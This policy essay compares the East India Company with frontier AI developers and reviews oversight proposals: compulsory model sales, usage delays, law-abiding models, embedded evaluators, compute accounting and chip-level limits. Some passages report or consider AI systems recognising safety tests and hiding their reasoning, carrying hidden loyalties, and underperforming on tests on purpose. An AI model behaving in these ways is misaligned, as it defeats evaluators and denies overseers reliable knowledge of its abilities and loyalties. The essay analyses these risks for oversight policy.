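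Distance made the East India Company harder to control, but it also kept the company's army far from Parliament. A letter from London to Calcutta took about six months, so the company's officers could start and finish a war before ministers heard about it. Because the army was on another continent, Parliament could wait 16 years after the Battle of Plassey to pass the Regulating Act. The company's directors, warehouses and money stayed in London, where ministers could reach them. An AI company's executives and data centres would also mostly be in its host state, which makes them easier to seize, but its systems could reach the government's own networks in seconds.

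The company's debts also strengthened Parliament's position. After gaining the right to collect taxes in Bengal, the company had promised the government £400,000 a year. By 1772 famine, military costs, high dividends and a banking crisis had left it unable to pay, and it asked for a loan. In 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act. Parliament also imposed new terms when the company's charter came up for renewal every 20 years.

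A leading AI developer with financial commitments as large as Anthropic's might get into similar trouble if its revenue fell short, and might have to ask the government for a loan. It wouldn't need one if its AI earned enough to pay the bills. American companies also don't normally have charters that expire, so Congress would have to decide for itself when to impose terms.

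## Measures proposed to keep a leader answerable

Most proposals for AI developers would set terms while outsiders can still see what a company is doing and stop it. Parliament, by contrast, imposed terms on the East India Company only after the company had conquered Bengal and run short of money. Few of the AI proposals are law, and some depend on tools that do not yet exist.

### Selling every model the company uses

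In her post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests requiring AI companies to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants it. A leader then couldn't keep its best system to itself while everyone else relied on weaker ones. Outsiders could test the model's capabilities, and overseers could use AI as good as the company's own.

In the earlier example of a research burst, the leader gained 75 points a year on Epoch AI's index. If it kept each model to itself for three months, the public would be using AI 18.75 points behind the leader's. Selling each model from the first day of internal use would remove that gap. Rivals would still be behind in what they could build, but they could distil the leader's AI researcher or rent it to speed up their own work.

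A company required to sell access to its models might comply by charging an absurd price, or by running a million copies for itself and selling access to a thousand. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers a partial remedy, though its main aim is to slow research. Companies would have to use at least a set share of their compute, perhaps 70 per cent, to serve outside customers. An auditor would still have to decide whether a model the company called experimental was really in use.

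The main objection to compulsory sales is that they would spread dangerous abilities. Under Cotra's rule, Anthropic could not have limited Mythos to selected companies. It would have had to either stop using the model or sell it to hackers too. A company that chose to stop would lose the advantage that worried Cotra. But its staff would need to use the model to find out how dangerous it was, and an exemption for safety testing could become a loophole.

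Compulsory sales would also help foreign developers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans closely. Someone who wants to restrain the leading company may welcome competitors catching up faster, but the American government probably would not. Selling only to approved buyers would reduce the problem, but officials would then decide who got the best AI.

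Another option is to delay the company's own use of a new model. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026), Amodei proposed legislation on 30 November 2026 that might include a 60- to 90-day wait before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. The AI Futures Project suggests a delay of about nine months from the end of training, so the public would probably get each model before the company's researchers could use it.

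Suppose that, during a burst, each generation of AI needs 30 days to build the next. The company would get through 12 generations in 360 days. If it had to wait 90 days before using each new model for AI research, each cycle would take 120 days and it would get through three. The wait would delay the company's independence without forcing it to sell anything dangerous, but auditors would have to judge which uses of a model counted as AI research.

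### Models that obey the law

Cotra also proposes making companies train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Companies would need internal controls that made it hard for the chief executive, or anyone else, to secretly train a model to do something different.

If an executive told such a model to build a hidden loyalty into army software, it would refuse, as an honest employee might, so anyone planning a crime would again have to recruit people. The state's police and armed forces could then use the company's AI without losing the ability to act against the company.

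An outside body would have to verify that the training had worked. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that Congress require companies to disclose the documents that set out the values and principles their models should follow, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's Constitution. Evaluators could then compare a model's behaviour with these documents. But a company that had trained a hidden loyalty into a model would leave that loyalty out of the document.

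Testing the model might not reveal the loyalty either. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a safety test. When testers told it that somebody was reading its reasoning, it wrote down much less. A disloyal model with the same abilities could behave well whenever it suspected a test, so evaluators would also need the training data and records of who had changed that data.

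It is also unclear what obeying the law would mean when the law is in dispute. Two courts reached opposite results on the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, under statutes with similar purposes. Lawyers doubted that the export order of June 2026 was valid, but Anthropic obeyed it. A model that always deferred to the president would be dangerous if the president broke the law. If the model interpreted the law itself, the company that trained its judgement would keep some of the power that Cotra wants to remove. A company or president with enough influence over Congress could also get the law changed.

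### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see this information and publish their conclusions about the risks.

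Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI so far. In October it gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools that its own risk assessment teams have. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can request removals only for certain kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

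OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table shows how much the arrangements at the two companies differ.

| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Some redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Narrow biosafety reviews | Needs permission to publish |
| Accenture | Anthropic | How the company trains and uses models | Anthropic pays for the work |
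| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against the company | Four months, with approved staff |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest run of trial-and-error training | Covers a single run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

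The consulting firm Accenture also runs a joint business group with Anthropic. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

OpenAI's arrangements have drawn more criticism. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that the industry has no standards yet for such work, and that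 OpenAI expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

Apollo's right to publish is also weaker than METR's at Anthropic. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

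thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. They might also miss the hidden loyalties that worry Cotra. Apollo looks for models that work against their developers' intentions, but a model secretly loyal to the company's leaders would be doing what its developers intended.

Evaluators may also lack the time and staff to understand what they see. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total and left much of their analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their admission that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". In a research burst, evaluators would have far more to read, and the only AI good enough to help might be the model under investigation.

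Embedded evaluators make it easier to see what a company is doing, but they can't stop it, and a company that admitted them voluntarily can later withdraw their access. Amodei's proposed legislation would make embedded evaluators compulsory and let the government block models that fail independent safety tests. thezvi supports compulsory evaluators in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but doubts that either company has yet given all the access it promised.

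### What the public and the government would learn

Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommend making companies more open about automated AI research and improving what they call state capacity, the government's ability to understand and respond to that research. Companies would voluntarily share what they know about how AI is improving, which research tasks it can do and how much of their own research they have automated. Congress would require disclosures about risk management and incidents, in addition to the documents on model behaviour, and would protect whistleblowers.

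Fist and colleagues cite two bills that would apply to internal models. Under the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, developers would send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require a report if an internal model showed, without prompting, that it could materially speed up or automate AI research.

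These reports would be of little use if nobody in government could check them. In June, officials relied on Amazon to tell them about the jailbreak of Fable 5. AI Futures Project wants the government to build its own ability to measure frontier models, partly with private tests that companies can't train for. A company might still teach a model to do badly on these tests. To check, evaluators could train a copy of the model on AI research tasks and see whether hidden abilities emerged. They could also use AI to search the company's records for signs that it had taught the model to do badly.

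### Accounting for compute

A company's use of compute might show that it is preparing a burst of research even if there is no sign of this in its models. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a system for publishing and checking how much of a company's compute goes to making AI more capable.

The company would first log every job on its chips. Each entry would record the chip type, the hours used and who ran the job. A research job's entry would also include its code and data, and links to any jobs it had started and to any AI agent that had started it. For a model answering questions, the entry would record the model, how much text it processed and whether the results were later used in training. Transcripts would also be available, except where a customer had paid for the company not to keep them.

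Staff would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. They would sort the jobs by purpose with the help of AI. Any job that helped make models more capable would count as capabilities work, even if it also improved safety. They would also estimate how much compute was idle.

The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. This is Dean and Larsen's example for a company that is not slowing down:

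| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with results later used for training | 2% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Each report would also explain the method, estimate the error and describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classed as something other than capabilities work. A third-party auditor would verify the report and list any discrepancies it could not resolve. Dean and Larsen want the figures to go into financial disclosures, or another channel where lying has serious legal consequences, so that the board has reason to check them too.

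Capabilities work accounts for 66 per cent of compute when the customer results used for training are included. In the example of a slowdown, this share falls to 20 per cent, while the share for serving customers rises to 51 per cent. The company would keep earning money from its chips but have less than a third as much compute for improving its models.

The effect on speed depends on who does the research. Under the square-root rule used earlier, research would run at about 55 per cent of its former speed if people did the work and only the compute for experiments fell. If AI systems running on the same chips did the work, research would run at about 30 per cent of its former speed, and the leader that gained 75 points a year would gain about 23.

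A limit on the share of compute would become looser over time. If the company's total compute doubled every year, 20 per cent of it would equal the original 66 per cent after about 21 months. If better methods also kept halving the compute needed for a given capability every eight months, the 20 per cent share would achieve as much as the original 66 per cent in a little over eight months. *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary* instead proposes a hard cap on the total compute used for internal research, which would stop extra chips from loosening the limit but would not offset better methods.

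Dean and Larsen think their basic system would not withstand a company determined to cheat. Its staff could run research on chips outside the log or label capabilities work as something else, and some might do so without telling their managers. They argue that more robust auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent, even under strong pressure to cheat. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, a company reporting 20 per cent for capabilities work might really be using 26 per cent. An auditor could still distinguish that from 66 per cent. But the estimate rests on argument rather than a trial, and a leader might need only a small amount of hidden compute if its methods were much better than anyone expected.

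AI Futures Project proposes a different way to reduce disputes over classification. On top of the 70 per cent for outside customers, a company would use perhaps 25 per cent of its compute for safety research and publish the results and most of the code. It would have little reason to do secret capabilities work there, since its competitors would benefit. However, it might keep its best methods out of the safety research to avoid publishing them, which would make the research less useful. The proposal therefore starts with only 5 per cent.

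### Limits built into the chips

Auditors can report that a company has broken a limit, but someone else has to stop the company. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes chips that could enforce limits themselves. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that could inspect everything going in and out. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

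The guarantee processors in a data centre could combine their records and prove, for example, that a model was trained with less than a certain amount of compute, without revealing the exact amount or how the model worked. They could also block a large training run unless the company had a valid licence, keep a model's weights from leaving approved chips, or require safety tests during training. Suppliers usually have no power over chips a company already has, but these processors would give outsiders that power.

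Several states could share the power to approve new rules and large runs. The guarantee processor would accept either only if enough of those states had approved it. If four of five states had to agree, any two could block a run, and if all five had to agree, any one could. A leading developer could then not escape the limits by winning over only its own government.

The chips would also stop working unless their owners installed an update regularly, perhaps every three months. This would keep the rules current, but a burst of research could begin and end between updates. The states could shorten the interval or require approval before each run. They would also need to agree on some work that nobody could later forbid. Otherwise, a few states could threaten to shut down the others' hospitals and banks by refusing to approve an update.

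In April 2025 the full system was still a design. Nvidia's chips could already encrypt work in progress, but not yet for jobs spread over several GPUs. Engineers still had to build an enclosure that could resist a determined state, and every country involved would have to trust the factories that made it. Nobody had yet devised tests that would work even if a company trained its model to fail them on purpose. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the system is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure and to support simpler rules.

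The first secure chips would also place no limits on the ordinary chips a leader already had. If its compute doubled every year and every new chip had a guarantee processor, half of its compute would still lack one after a year, and a quarter after two. Governments would have to require the processors well before anyone had a decisive lead, or make companies replace the older chips.

### Whether to keep rivals level or give them time

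Cotra also considers trying to keep several companies at the same level of capability. Customers and governments could then turn to a rival if one company abused its position, and use the rivals' models to inspect the leader's. But she notes that a tighter race leaves less time to make AI safe, and that deliberately keeping companies level would be difficult.

A company with a three-month lead can spend three months on safety work and still be first, while one that is level with its rivals loses ground as soon as it pauses. Rodriguez points out that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. Companies have still voluntarily delayed training despite competition, though only for weeks. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026, and Amodei announced that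 Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

A rule that applied to every frontier developer could preserve competition and give them all more time. If each had to wait 90 days or move the same share of compute away from capabilities work, none would fall behind the others by complying. An American rule would not bind foreign developers, but they might gain less than expected because they would have fewer new American models to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute would shrink the United States' lead over China but probably not eliminate it.

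A government that can block any model to enforce such a rule can also use that power to reward loyal companies and punish critics. It might exempt one developer in return for control of its systems. The danger of concentrated power would then move from the company to the state, which already has police and an army. Fist and colleagues therefore want to avoid both creating a regulator that officials are likely to misuse and putting more cautious laboratories at a disadvantage.

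Some rules give officials more discretion than others. AI Futures Project argues that limits on compute are relatively hard to abuse because they apply equally to every frontier company. It thinks a well-run system of risk limits would be safer, since it would let companies advance quickly when that was safe and make them slow down when it was not. For illustration, it suggests capping each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover at about 1 per cent a month. But nobody can measure that chance precisely, so officials who disliked a company could favour the assessors who gave it the worst score.

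If two companies both limited capabilities work to 20 per cent of their compute, one that had twice as much compute as its nearest rival would still have twice as much for that work. But if AI systems did the research, the limit would stretch a three-month burst of progress to about ten months. The courts took six to seven months to rule on Anthropic's exclusion from military work, so judges could rule on a similar dispute, with either the company or the government, before the burst ended.
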